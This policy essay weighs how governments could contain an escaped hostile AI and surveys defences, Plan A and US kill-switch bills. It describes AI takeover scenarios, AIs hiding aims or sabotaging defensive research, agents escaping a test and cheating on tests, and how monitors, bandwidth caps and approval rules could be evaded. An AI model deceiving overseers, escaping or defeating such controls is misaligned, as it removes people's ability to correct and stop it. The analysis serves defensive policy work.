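X and Y could also act without waiting. On day 9 there are about 23 copies. Suppose two are in Z, and X and Y delete all the others. By day 23 the two would have become 256, less than a tenth as many as if everyone had waited, and the window would stay open until day 35. Going first is clearly better on these figures, but they leave out what the AI might learn. The copies in Z would have two weeks to study how X and Y found the others, and they could hide or move to a fourth country.

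If X switched off its own data centres first, Z would also have some evidence that the emergency was real, because a government that had invented it to hurt a rival would be unlikely to start that way. Z might still suspect that X had stopped only its oldest machines, so it would want to send observers or see the electricity readings.

X can also help Z check for itself by sending a digital fingerprint of the AI's weights, a short number calculated from the file. Z's technicians could then search their own disks for a match without letting any foreigners in. A match would be strong evidence that the file was there, but failing to find one would prove little, because changing even one number in the weights changes the fingerprint. So X could also send the addresses of the servers that the copies contact, which Z could compare with its own network records. None of this would reveal how to build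 the model.

While Z checks, it could agree to a smaller step, such as isolating the suspect data centre from outside networks for 48 hours and renewing the isolation if the evidence gets stronger. A false alarm would then do Z little harm, and X and Y would get most of what they need during those two weeks.

If Z refused even that, X and Y could block traffic from its data centre at their own borders. Some of X's generals might prefer to sabotage the building on day 9, when only two copies are inside. They would have to be sure that both copies were still there and that Z wouldn't attack in return. If they were wrong about the copies, X would have confirmed Z's suspicions and lost any chance of its help in finding them.

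If Z instead finds a copy and shuts down on day 23, X's data centres will already have been idle for two weeks, and its companies will want them back. The three governments could have search teams from two countries check every site separately, then use the two independent lists of copies found to estimate how many were missed. They could then restart the same share of each country's machines each day. But if Z reconnected early, companies in X and Y would demand the same treatment, and all three countries might reconnect on the date the least patient government chose.

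## Building defences over a longer delay

A delay of several years would allow work that nobody could finish in weeks, such as refitting buildings, rewriting the software that controls power stations and stockpiling medicine. Whether this work would help depends on how a hostile AI would defeat people. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published with Scott Alexander and others in April 2025, describes one way in detail. In its worse ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain races a Chinese rival and wrongly believes that its AI is trustworthy. By 2030 a system called Consensus-1 controls most of the world. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have silently infected almost everyone, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones to kill the survivors.

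### Buterin's defences

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the AI 2027 scenario gives one AI enormous new powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly unchanged. Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. Buterin expects slower progress but accepts the scenario's assumptions for the sake of argument.

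Against biological weapons, he would make each infected person pass the disease to far fewer others. Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light might cut transmission fourfold. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune defences of the airways by a factor of 1.5. Together that makes

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Buterin estimates that the measures together would cut transmission by a factor of perhaps 10 to 20, and says this would stop even measles. A measles patient infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so a tenfold cut would not stop the disease and an eighteenfold cut would only just do so. The estimate also assumes that almost everyone takes part. If only half of transmission happens in places with cleaner air, the fourfold cut from cleaner air shrinks to a factor of 1.6, and the combined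 cut to a factor of about 7.

Buterin also wants sensors that read the genetic sequences of viruses in the environment, including unknown ones, so that a weapon could not spread unnoticed. These defences wouldn't have to work perfectly, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has good reason not to risk an attack that would probably fail in part. He admits that such a war would still be extremely dangerous. His biological defences don't cover tiny drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules).

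He acknowledges that he is more optimistic about software than most security experts. If everyone has AI tools that find flaws, developers can run them on each program before releasing it and leave attackers with nothing to find. He expects flaws to survive in unimportant software, and wherever people can't say precisely what a program should do, but thinks neither exception covers the systems that keep people alive. Some of his evidence is weak. He extrapolates a falling rate of flaws per thousand lines of code from a survey that an AI research tool compiled.

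An AI might also persuade people not to defend themselves. To counter this, Buterin proposes more varied information sources and an AI on each person's device that is loyal to its user and checks what others tell them. An app in Taiwan already does a little of this by scanning messages on people's phones. If a few politicians, officials and programmers make the decisions that matter, protecting them first would provide much of the benefit.

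All of this works only if Consensus-1 does not control every local police force and army, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and cannot control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

### Kokotajlo's answers

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that slower progress would leave more room for defences, that careful preparation could foil any particular method of attack, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the scenario. He mainly disagrees about who would build the defences.

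Buterin imagines the world's second-strongest AI installing the sensors and filters. Kokotajlo replies that no such AI is on people's side in the scenario. Nobody has worked out how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so a personal adviser would be no more trustworthy than the system it was checking. Kokotajlo also imagines the leading companies absorbing or crushing their rivals during 2028. The medical breakthroughs still happen, but hostile AIs produce nearly all of them.

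Those AIs could sabotage defensive work without looking guilty, by funding many impressive projects and neglecting the few that would stop them. Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, suggested that the company test for this by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defences, asking human experts for their own 50, and looking for good ideas that the AI had left out. Kokotajlo doubted this would settle anything, because staff would disagree about whether an omission was sinister. Lukas Finnveden replied that pressure from a whole company would have a substantial effect, and Kokotajlo conceded the point. He had been imagining a company where a few junior employees were worried but the leaders trusted the AI.

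Kokotajlo also fears that a friendly AI six months behind a hostile one would lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. Davidson thinks six months matters little when installing physical equipment takes years. Both could be right, because a six-month lead might decide a contest over software flaws but make almost no difference to how many buildings have filters.

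Good defences might not be enough to win a war. Kokotajlo argues that even if France's power grid and networks resisted every intrusion, France would still have to beat an army of robots and drones from American and Chinese factories. Finnveden suggests giving different military units AIs from different companies, though he warns that the AIs might all be hostile and agree to divide the spoils. Davidson asks why one of them wouldn't betray the others to people for a reward. Finnveden doubts that people would credibly offer enough.

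The two also differ over what kind of defence to prefer. Buterin would rather help people protect themselves ("armor the sheep") than hunt down attackers, because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack. Kokotajlo answers that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since body armour for everyone isn't feasible. He thinks the most powerful AI has to be trustworthy however well people protect themselves. He challenged Buterin to write his own scenario showing who would build the defensive tools and when. The challenge is fair because much of the dispute is about whether those tools would arrive before hostile AIs could block them.

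### Four premises

The case for spending years on defences needs four things to be true.

1. A takeover depends on weak points that people can identify.
2. People can close them before the delay ends.
3. People can trust the AI systems that help them.
4. The hostile AI doesn't gain more from the same time.

Abram Demski disputes the first premise in the same discussion because he thinks a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would probably find a better method than any that people could list. But some defences work against methods nobody has listed. An air filter removes a virus that nobody predicted, and a locked valve stays shut no matter why somebody wants it open. The premise is reasonable for broad defences like these but weak for defences against one imagined plot.

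The second premise depends on money and public support at least as much as on technology. A country that refitted 5% of its buildings each year would be only half finished after ten years, and the benefit of clean air would by then be about 1.6-fold instead of fourfold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI takeover, notes that even Covid-19 did not lead to massive investment in fast defences. A long, quiet delay would give politicians even less reason to spend.

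Trust is easier to establish for some tasks than for others. If an AI claims that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, it can supply a mathematical proof, and a much simpler program can check each step. Technicians can test a filter with a particle counter. Advice about which defences to leave out is harder to check, and Kokotajlo expects the sabotage there. People could therefore have an AI they aren't sure they can trust write proofs, but choose the projects themselves.

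The fourth premise is probably the weakest if the hostile AI is already free. Suppose, with invented figures, that defenders need 24 months, while the AI could find a way through in three months with all the computing power it wants. If people hold it to a tenth of that power, it needs 30 months and the defenders finish first. But if the AI also steadily improves its methods, getting twice as much from each chip every year, it finishes after about 17 months, seven months before the defenders. With the same rate of improvement but only a hundredth of the power, it would need about 50 months.

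### Safeguards that intelligence can't remove

Security engineers propose defending against an attacker that can think of anything by relying on limits that intelligence can't overcome. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* summarises Vermeer and Heitzenrater's RAND work on this idea. They look for limits in three areas: how much computation a problem needs, how much information a message contains, and what anyone can do to physical objects. They present the approach as a hypothesis and don't claim that it would give perfect protection.

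The method has four parts. "Primitives" are building blocks that rest on physics or mathematics, and "protocols" describe how to combine them. "Practices" keep the result usable for people, and a "threat model" states exactly what the attacker can do. In the example, Alice sends Bob a message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. AIvan's attacks escalate from finding stored keys to inventing new physics. Alice and Bob respond by keeping their keys offline, blocking stray radio signals with metal shielding, using codes designed to resist quantum computers and, as a last resort, using a one-time pad.

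A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message, which the sender uses once and then destroys. For a message M and key K, both strings of ones and zeros, the sender transmits

C = M ⊕ K

where ⊕ flips each digit of M wherever K has a one. For every possible message of the same length, exactly one key would have produced C, and all keys are equally likely. AIvan therefore can't tell whether Alice wrote STOP or WAIT, however clever it is. It can still steal the key, block the message or deceive Bob.

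Vermeer and Heitzenrater take the risk of deception seriously but point out that persuasion doesn't always work, and that each attempt may expose the AI. They suggest requiring several people to approve an action. Suppose AIvan has a 50% chance of persuading any one person. If five guards must all agree, its chance of persuading them is about 3%. If three of the five are enough, its chance is 50%. If AIvan can persuade 90% of people, its chance is 59% even when all five must agree. These figures assume that each guard decides independently, which would be false if one forged report convinced them all.

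Such safeguards have a mixed record against human attackers. The Stuxnet worm reached equipment at an Iranian nuclear site that had no internet connection, probably on a USB drive. A person can defeat a room's shielding by carrying a phone inside. Protecting every water plant, vehicle and weapons store is also far harder than protecting one message, and engineers would have to keep retesting the safeguards for years, which is possible only if AI improves slowly enough. The attempt still seems worthwhile because safeguards at the target work no matter who built the AI. A second lock on a chemical store helps even against a stolen model or one that anyone can download, which a treaty with developers does nothing about. Even safeguards that eventually fail delay the attacker and increase the chance that somebody notices, as Vermeer and Heitzenrater note.

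### Resilience

Resilience means being able to keep people alive while normal services are down. Gruetzemacher values it because it reduces the harm done by drastic containment. If people still have food, medicine and basic electricity, a government can cut networks or power for longer, and on weaker evidence.

In the earlier example, leaders had to be about 31% sure of the danger before ordering a two-week national power cut that would cost €22.4 billion. If local food stocks, several weeks' supply of essential medicines and small power networks that can run on their own reduced that cost by three quarters, to €5.6 billion, leaders would need to be only about 10% sure. The government could also keep the power off for eight weeks at the original cost.

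These preparations don't depend on guessing how the AI will attack, and they don't need help from an AI. They are also useful in storms and ordinary blackouts. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* asks which "no regret" investments would benefit societies whether or not a new risk materialises, and stocks of insulin are a plausible example. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Jackson argues that resilience should be a core part of a country's strategy for competing in AI. Smith and colleagues report that participants in the Robot Insurgency exercise ranked more resilient infrastructure among three priorities to develop before a crisis, along with rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks and a detailed response plan.

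The case against preparing is mostly about cost. If preparation saves €16.8 billion in a national shutdown and the chance of one is 1% a year, it saves an average of €168 million a year. Benefits in storms and other outages would have to justify any spending above that. Governments also need to choose carefully what they make resilient, because extra fuel helps hospital patients through a shutdown but may keep the AI running if it is stored at a data centre.

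### Cutting computing power for one or two years

Years of preparation are only possible if something holds back the most dangerous AI for that long. In January 2025 Buterin proposed a capability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. Windows Central quotes his claim that a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. The time would presumably go into speeding up defensive technology while keeping control of it decentralised and democratic, an approach Buterin (2025) calls d/acc in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*.

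The comparison with wartime is plausible for work that people have neglected, such as writing plans or buying existing equipment. It is much less plausible for work that is slow even when people give it priority. If a factory needs nine months to build a transformer, or a trial follows patients for a year, fear won't make the work a hundred times faster.

The outcome also differs greatly between the two ends of his range. In the invented race between the AI and the defenders, a 90% cut in computing power left the defenders seven months too slow, while a 99% cut gave them more than two years to spare. But cutting everyone's computing power would slow the defenders' own AI tools too. Somebody would have to decide who kept the remaining 1–10%, and hospitals, banks and security researchers would all have strong claims.

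The cut would require governments to register AI hardware, verify its location and fit industrial machines with a trusted chip that controls whether they keep running. Almost every country with many chips would also have to take part. A critic quoted by Coinlive called the idea naive without military enforcement, which they thought would never happen. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult to some extent. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection about enforcement.

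### Plan A

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published a much longer plan, *AI 2040*, which describes a world in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents the plan, known as Plan A, as a recommendation and not a prediction. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that the delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence raises.

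The main problem is alignment, which means making an AI reliably pursue the aims people intend. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says a pause of a few months probably wouldn't be enough to solve it. A capable AI with the wrong aims might hide them until it no longer needed to, so researchers couldn't simply test for the fault and fix it. They might also have to restart training several times with a different design. He doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers working alone.

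Plan A would therefore use AIs to do most of the research. AI development would continue under a ceiling that both countries raised together, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, describes how people would control these AIs without fully trusting them. Guards would search everyone leaving the data centres, AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour, and network connections would be so slow that copying out the weights would take decades.

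That last safeguard also limits how much useful output the site can send. For a 500-gigabyte model to take 20 years to send out, the whole site's connection must be capped at about six kilobits a second, or roughly one page of text every six seconds. A larger model would allow a faster connection, but the limit still suits research that ends in a short proof better than serving millions of customers.

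The agreement would need joint control over the supply of new chips, a record of where existing chips are, and data centres that each side could inspect. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop, possibly longer, since Barnett and colleagues found in 2025 that several of the technologies involved had no working prototype. According to 80,000 Hours, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, which is small compared with the price of the data centres.

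Plan A would also require AI companies to publish how they train their models, so that outsiders could check their work. A critic in the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement argued that this could be fatal, because if researchers published a method efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware, limits on large data centres would no longer help. A supporter replied that the plan would also slow the search for better methods, and Finnveden pointed out that with secrecy, two governments could each use such a discovery without telling the other. Another participant preferred to restrict the supply of chips much more tightly, which might buy 15 to 30 years.

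A longer delay has its own risks. Alexander points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, that better chips will eventually make secret projects easier, and that postponing AI also postpones its help with dangers such as pandemics. If an agreement collapsed, the next race could start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as the race the agreement had interrupted. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this is a small drawback to somebody who already expects disaster, but a serious one to somebody who thinks the danger is modest.

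To take invented figures, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 60% without a deal, 10% with a lasting one and 80% if the deal collapses. The deal is then worth making if the chance of collapse is below about 71%. If the three risks are instead 10%, 3% and 30%, the chance of collapse must be below about 26%.

Plan A's remedy is to let each side destroy the other's new computing power if the deal fails. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, for example, and their chips would stop without regular coded messages from China. The threat is meant to be bloodless, but a hostile AI could shut down American machines by jamming the messages. If it stole China's codes, it could also forge messages that kept machines running after China had tried to stop them. 80,000 Hours reports Plan A's own estimate that it, or something like it, has a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does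 happen, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

### Before a hostile AI exists and after

Plan A's decade begins before any hostile AI has appeared, so it is not a delay window in the sense used so far. Buterin's cut could come before or after a hostile AI escapes. The four premises are much easier to satisfy beforehand.

| Premise | Delay agreed before a hostile AI exists | Delay won during a conflict |
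| --- | --- | --- |
| People can identify the weak points | Engineers can test systems openly and share the results | Engineers can see some of the AI's methods, but it may be reading their reports |
| People can close them in time | Years, if the agreement lasts | Probably days or weeks |
| People can trust the AIs that help | Researchers can compare systems that different companies trained | The hostile AI may have tampered with any connected system |
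| The hostile AI doesn't gain more | The main dangers are secret projects and a faster race if the deal collapses | The AI uses the same time to hide, spread and improve |

An agreement can't guarantee the easier case. If one copy had already escaped and was still hidden when the two governments signed, it would have the same ten years as everyone else. It could also read published research, including any reports on the defences people were building. The inspections would still hinder it, because most of the world's chips would be in buildings where inspectors checked what they ran.

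## Emergency plans and the legal power to act on them

A playbook is a written plan that names the trigger, the person who decides, the steps and the people who carry them out. Governments, researchers and AI companies have published a lot about AI emergencies, but very little of it is specific enough for a duty officer to follow during one.

Suppose a cloud company has a one-page emergency plan. If a customer's account sends more than 400 gigabytes in an hour to addresses it has never contacted, the night manager suspends the account within 15 minutes. Two engineers, whose phone numbers are on the page, copy the machine's disk and switch the machine off, while a lawyer calls the customer. The company practises this every three months. It keeps the plan on paper because an AI that had broken into the company's files could read a digital copy or change the phone numbers in it.

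Other documents do only part of this job. A framework divides up responsibilities and sorts incidents by severity, but leaves the actions to others. A research proposal recommends actions, but nobody has to follow it. In an exercise, people act out an emergency and find gaps in their plans, but they still have to fill those gaps afterward. A bill creates a legal power only if legislators pass it.

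A document's title is a poor guide to whether it is an emergency plan. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* is a research proposal, and the US National Cyber Incident Response Plan is a framework. It is more useful to check each document for a trigger, a decision-maker, steps, resources and rehearsal. Governments may have secret plans that include all five, but outsiders can't check them, and a private data centre manager who had to carry one out might never have seen it.

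### The American plan for a "black" cyber emergency

In November 2026 Newsweek reported that the United States had drawn up plans for a "black" cyberattack, the highest level on the government's scale. The plan is older than that sounds. According to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ: Κυβερνοεπίθεση επιπέδου «Black»* (2026), a Greek summary of the article, it is the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which the government first published in 2016. CISA released a draft update in December 2024 and took public comments until February 2025. The draft includes this scale:

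| Level | Colour | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or insignificant |
| 1 | Green | Unlikely to have wider consequences |
| 2 | Yellow | Could have wider consequences |
| 3 | Orange | Likely to have a measurable effect on national security, public safety or the economy |
| 4 | Red | Likely to have significant consequences |
| 5 | Black | An imminent threat to essential infrastructure, stable government or lives |

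The scale measures damage, so it doesn't need a separate category for hostile AI. If a hostile AI cut power to three states, officials could declare a black-level emergency before they knew who or what had done it. That is an advantage because participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise relied heavily on knowing the attacker.

But a scale based on damage is badly suited to acting early. A model that had recently escaped, copied itself onto three rented servers and harmed nobody would probably rate as White or Green, even though a fast response would do the most good at that stage. If its copies doubled every 12 hours, there would be tens of thousands a week later, and the incident might only then reach Orange.

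Snyder's *The U.S. Government Has Developed A Plan For A Catastrophic Level 5* quotes Newsweek on each agency's role under the draft plan. A Cyber Unified Coordination Group would run the federal response. The FBI would investigate and counter the threat, CISA would give victims technical help, and intelligence officials would gather and analyse information. This arrangement is suited to attacks by humans, whom the FBI can arrest. If the attacker is a hostile AI, there may be nobody to arrest, and none of these agencies has the specific job of getting the AI switched off.

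Snyder, a blogger who expects the worst, also asks how the officials would talk to one another if the power grids were down. According to Enikos, CISA warned in 2022 that the first two days after a cyberattack could bring confusion, failing communications and lost digital evidence. Those two days would be more than a quarter of the seven-day window in the invented example.

The Department of Homeland Security, which wrote the 2016 version of the plan, called it a strategic framework and not a tactical or operational plan, so it would be a little unfair to criticise it for not being a playbook. CISA rehearses parts of the response roughly every two years in a national exercise called Cyber Storm, but the exercise covers cyberattacks in general.

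### Guidance for companies that train AI

In October 2026 the US agencies CISA, NIST and the National Security Agency published ten practices for organisations that train and evaluate advanced AI. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, according to iXBT's *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), a Russian summary. The agencies write "superintelligence" instead of "AI" because an executive order requires it.

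To prepare, an organisation lists its equipment and risks, limits what each agent can reach and checks its suppliers. It then watches the agents continuously. In an incident, it isolates the affected systems, cancels credentials, rebuilds whatever the agents have compromised and works out how far the damage goes. It should also look for the root cause as well as repairing the flaw that the agents used. That advice would have helped OpenAI in early July, when it rebuilt its package store and restarted its tests too soon.

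Organisations should test their recovery procedures in advance and record their decisions, including any remaining risks. Afterwards they should tell everyone affected, inform the government as the law requires and, where appropriate, publish what happened.

As iXBT notes, the document contains no fundamentally new methods. It collects existing ones into an unranked checklist. A company could build a decent playbook from it by adding names, limits and phone numbers. But it is written for the organisations that train and test AI, so it is less useful to a hosting company or a hospital that finds somebody else's agent on its machines. It also gives the government no power to make anyone act.

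### The AI Kill Switch Act

Of the three bills in Congress that deal with the power to stop an AI, only the AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the model down. The secretary would act through the director of CISA, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the company would carry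 out the order, because the bill gives officials no access to its servers.

The power would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. The company would also have to offer such technology to outside customers and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Before giving an order, the secretary would have to determine that one of these things had happened:

- Somebody or something sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut the AI down.
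- The AI did something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- The AI hid a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The AI pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by getting hold of its own weights without permission.

The last two are the most useful for a short delay, because officials could act before anyone died. They are also very broad. Agents already cheat on tests and try to hide it, so a secretary who wanted to punish a company could probably find a qualifying incident in most months. The proportionality requirement and the right to appeal are the main protections against such misuse.

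A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider the order, and if the secretary didn't answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would stay in force while the secretary considered the request, which is the right choice for an emergency. Frontier companies would dislike this rule, since a mistaken shutdown could last for days.

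### What the bill would miss

All four triggers apply only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were in a structured test when they broke into Hugging Face. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so a government lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out. OpenAI's lawyer could reply that the test was still running and that the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". The draft is time-stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI admitted its role, so its drafters can't have had the case in mind, although news reports link the bill to the July incident. They could add one sentence to cover agents that escape from a test.

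In some of the hardest cases, the bill also directs orders at the wrong party. The mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' example probably earns too little for the bill to cover it, and the developer that licensed the model can't reach the firm's machines, so it couldn't comply if the secretary ordered it to shut the model down. The bill doesn't let the secretary order a cloud provider, a building's operator or a utility to act unless that company also qualifies as an AI provider. The bill might still help over several years, because developers required to be able to shut down their models might stop licensing copies they can't control.

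Several of the time limits are long compared with a delay window. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. It would have to obey an order "as soon as practicable", with no fixed deadline. A technical defect wouldn't count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. A company that found a switch broken on the first day of an emergency could therefore legally take longer than the 28-day window to repair it.

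Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The larger fine is about 15% of daily revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. That would hurt, but the department could impose it only after notice and a chance for a hearing, so it would do little to speed up a reluctant company in the first week. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, which might be faster.

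The bill requires a company that receives an order to preserve the model's weights and records, which investigators would need. But the company would then have to guard a working copy of the hostile AI, ideally on a disconnected disk, while everyone else was trying to delete their copies.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government very probably couldn't use such a law immediately against an intrusion. He thinks officials are more likely to misuse it, and that companies would do no more than the law requires. His worry about companies applies to almost any safety rule, but the limits on whom the secretary could order support his doubt about immediate use.

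A critic named Marlin, quoted by Computer Weekly, argues that nobody has defined who decides on a shutdown, how fast, or what happens when a false alarm shuts down something critical. The AI Kill Switch Act settles who decides. The objection is largely correct about speed and false alarms, although the department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules. Marlin also warns that a shutdown button at every major AI company would be a target for anyone who wanted to steal it, fake an order or demand a ransom. A company that received an order by phone would need a way to check that it came from the secretary.

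### The other two bills

The Stop Rogue AI Act is about agents inside an organisation's own network. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents in government and corporate systems. NIST would write the standards. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) adds that the guidelines would cover how to track agents, verify who built them and decide whether their activity is an accepted use. The bill wouldn't let an official order a shutdown, but it would help with detection, because a company that keeps a list of its agents can notice one that isn't on it.

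Sources give different dates for the bill's introduction. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, gives 9 September, while ITPro gives 15 September and WLRN still listed the bill as awaiting introduction in mid-September. The sponsors most likely announced it first and filed it a few days later.

The AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September its Senate sponsor, the Republican John Kennedy, asked for unanimous consent to advance it, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that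 checks prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks instead, and Kennedy refused because another study would mean more delay. Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September, according to ITPro.

Kennedy's approach avoids the risk of a politician shutting down a company for the wrong reasons. But it does nothing about a company that is slow to see the danger, as OpenAI was in June and July, or one that refuses to act because it would lose customers.

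| Bill | Who could order what | Last reported position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security could order a large AI company to restrict or shut down its own model | In the House since 23 July |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody; NIST would write standards | In the House since September |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Nobody outside the company, which would have to have a switch | Fast-track attempt blocked in the Senate on 16 September; House bill introduced on 24 September |

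The latest of these reports date from early October, when none of the three bills had become law. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a few weeks after the time of writing in December 2026. Any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

The chances of any such law also depend on the president. Trump has said that existing powers are enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) interpreted this as an indication that he wouldn't sign new rules. But prosecution comes after the harm, so it can't replace a power to stop a system within hours. Colgan and colleagues found that existing powers don't clearly let officials cut off a data centre's electricity.

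Broader proposals have also been slow. Under the Frontier Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in the House in July, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike the trigger in the AI Kill Switch Act, this one concerns future harm, so it might allow an earlier order. Senators from both parties were working on a different bill that included government auditors and gave the federal courts a role in blocking dangerous models. By 29 September their talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether they could even introduce a bill before the November elections, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

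### China, Britain and the European Union

China has stronger general powers. It grades emergencies on four levels. The State Council, its cabinet, can approve temporary limits on communications in a particular area. In February 2025 the government revised its national emergency plan and added AI safety to the risks it covers.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes how Chinese authorities are extending a four-phase system of prevention, warning, response and recovery to advanced AI. It found that concrete mechanisms for prevention and warning were still under development. The paper suggests borrowing from the safety policies of leading AI companies, which test models for dangerous abilities before release and tie each level of danger to measures planned in advance. Officials would then have a technical trigger for acting, rather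 than only a general instruction to be alert. But the proposal mostly covers the period before an AI escapes, so officials would still have to work out which machines to stop afterwards.

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 may be the closest thing in a democracy to a ready-made legal power to act on an emergency plan. Ministers can make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption to energy, money or communications. The regulations can allow officials to take or destroy property, so they could plausibly cover a data centre. They must be necessary and urgent, and they lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament doesn't approve them. No British government has used these powers, even during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Act contains no steps for dealing with an AI.

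The European Union relies more on its power over the market. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Withdrawing a model from sale may not stop a copy that is already running on stolen machines, and the police and electricity grids belong to the member states. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code published in 2025 sets deadlines for these reports, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious security breach, such as a model copying out its own weights.

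China's rules on cyber incidents are much stricter for operators of critical infrastructure, who must report serious cases within an hour. The table shows the different deadlines applied to the slower version of the invented example, in which copies double every 48 hours and detection takes three days.

| Rule | Deadline | Latest day the government hears | Copies by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
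| Chinese rules for critical infrastructure | 1 hour | Day 3 | 3 |
| EU code, disruption of infrastructure | 2 days | Day 5 | 6 |
| EU code, security breach | 5 days | Day 8 | 16 |
| Proposed AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | Day 18 | 512 |

If the government then needs two days to decide and four to act, even the American deadline leaves four days of the 28-day window. In the faster version, where the window is seven days, none of the deadlines would leave enough time for that response. The Chinese rule covers cyber incidents at important facilities, so it wouldn't necessarily apply to an AI company whose model had escaped quietly.

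### What researchers offer an official

Somani and colleagues' July 2025 report for RAND is a good list of what to prepare for detecting a loss of control, deciding when to escalate, and containing the system. They recommend that companies and governments agree on definitions and warning thresholds, set up ways to report incidents, and practise together. A minister could use the list to assign work to departments. But the report doesn't set the thresholds or name the people who would act on them. A general report can't really do that, because both depend on each country's law and each company's machines.

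Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* is more useful to an official deciding where AI should be allowed to work. It mainly proposes controlling three things outside the model: the setting in which people use it, the tools and resources it can reach, and what it may do without approval. Before putting an AI in a water plant, for example, the official could ask whether it needs internet access and whether it can change chemical doses by itself. Denying it both would make an escape harder and leave responders with less to shut down. Officials can set these limits today without solving any deep technical problem.

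The same ideas help much less once a model has escaped, because permissions no longer constrain it. Apollo Research includes emergency response among the things governments and companies should prepare, alongside testing and monitoring. Its document gives good reasons to plan ahead, but doesn't tell officials whom to call during an incident.

Gruetzemacher's paper comes closest to listing the options officials would have in such an emergency. His three classes of response range from isolating one facility, through dividing up a national network, to measures that would themselves be disasters, which seem to include a long national power cut. He proposes matching the harm from the response to the harm from the incident. An official can use this rule to quickly reject some options, such as blacking out a country to stop an agent that is sending spam.

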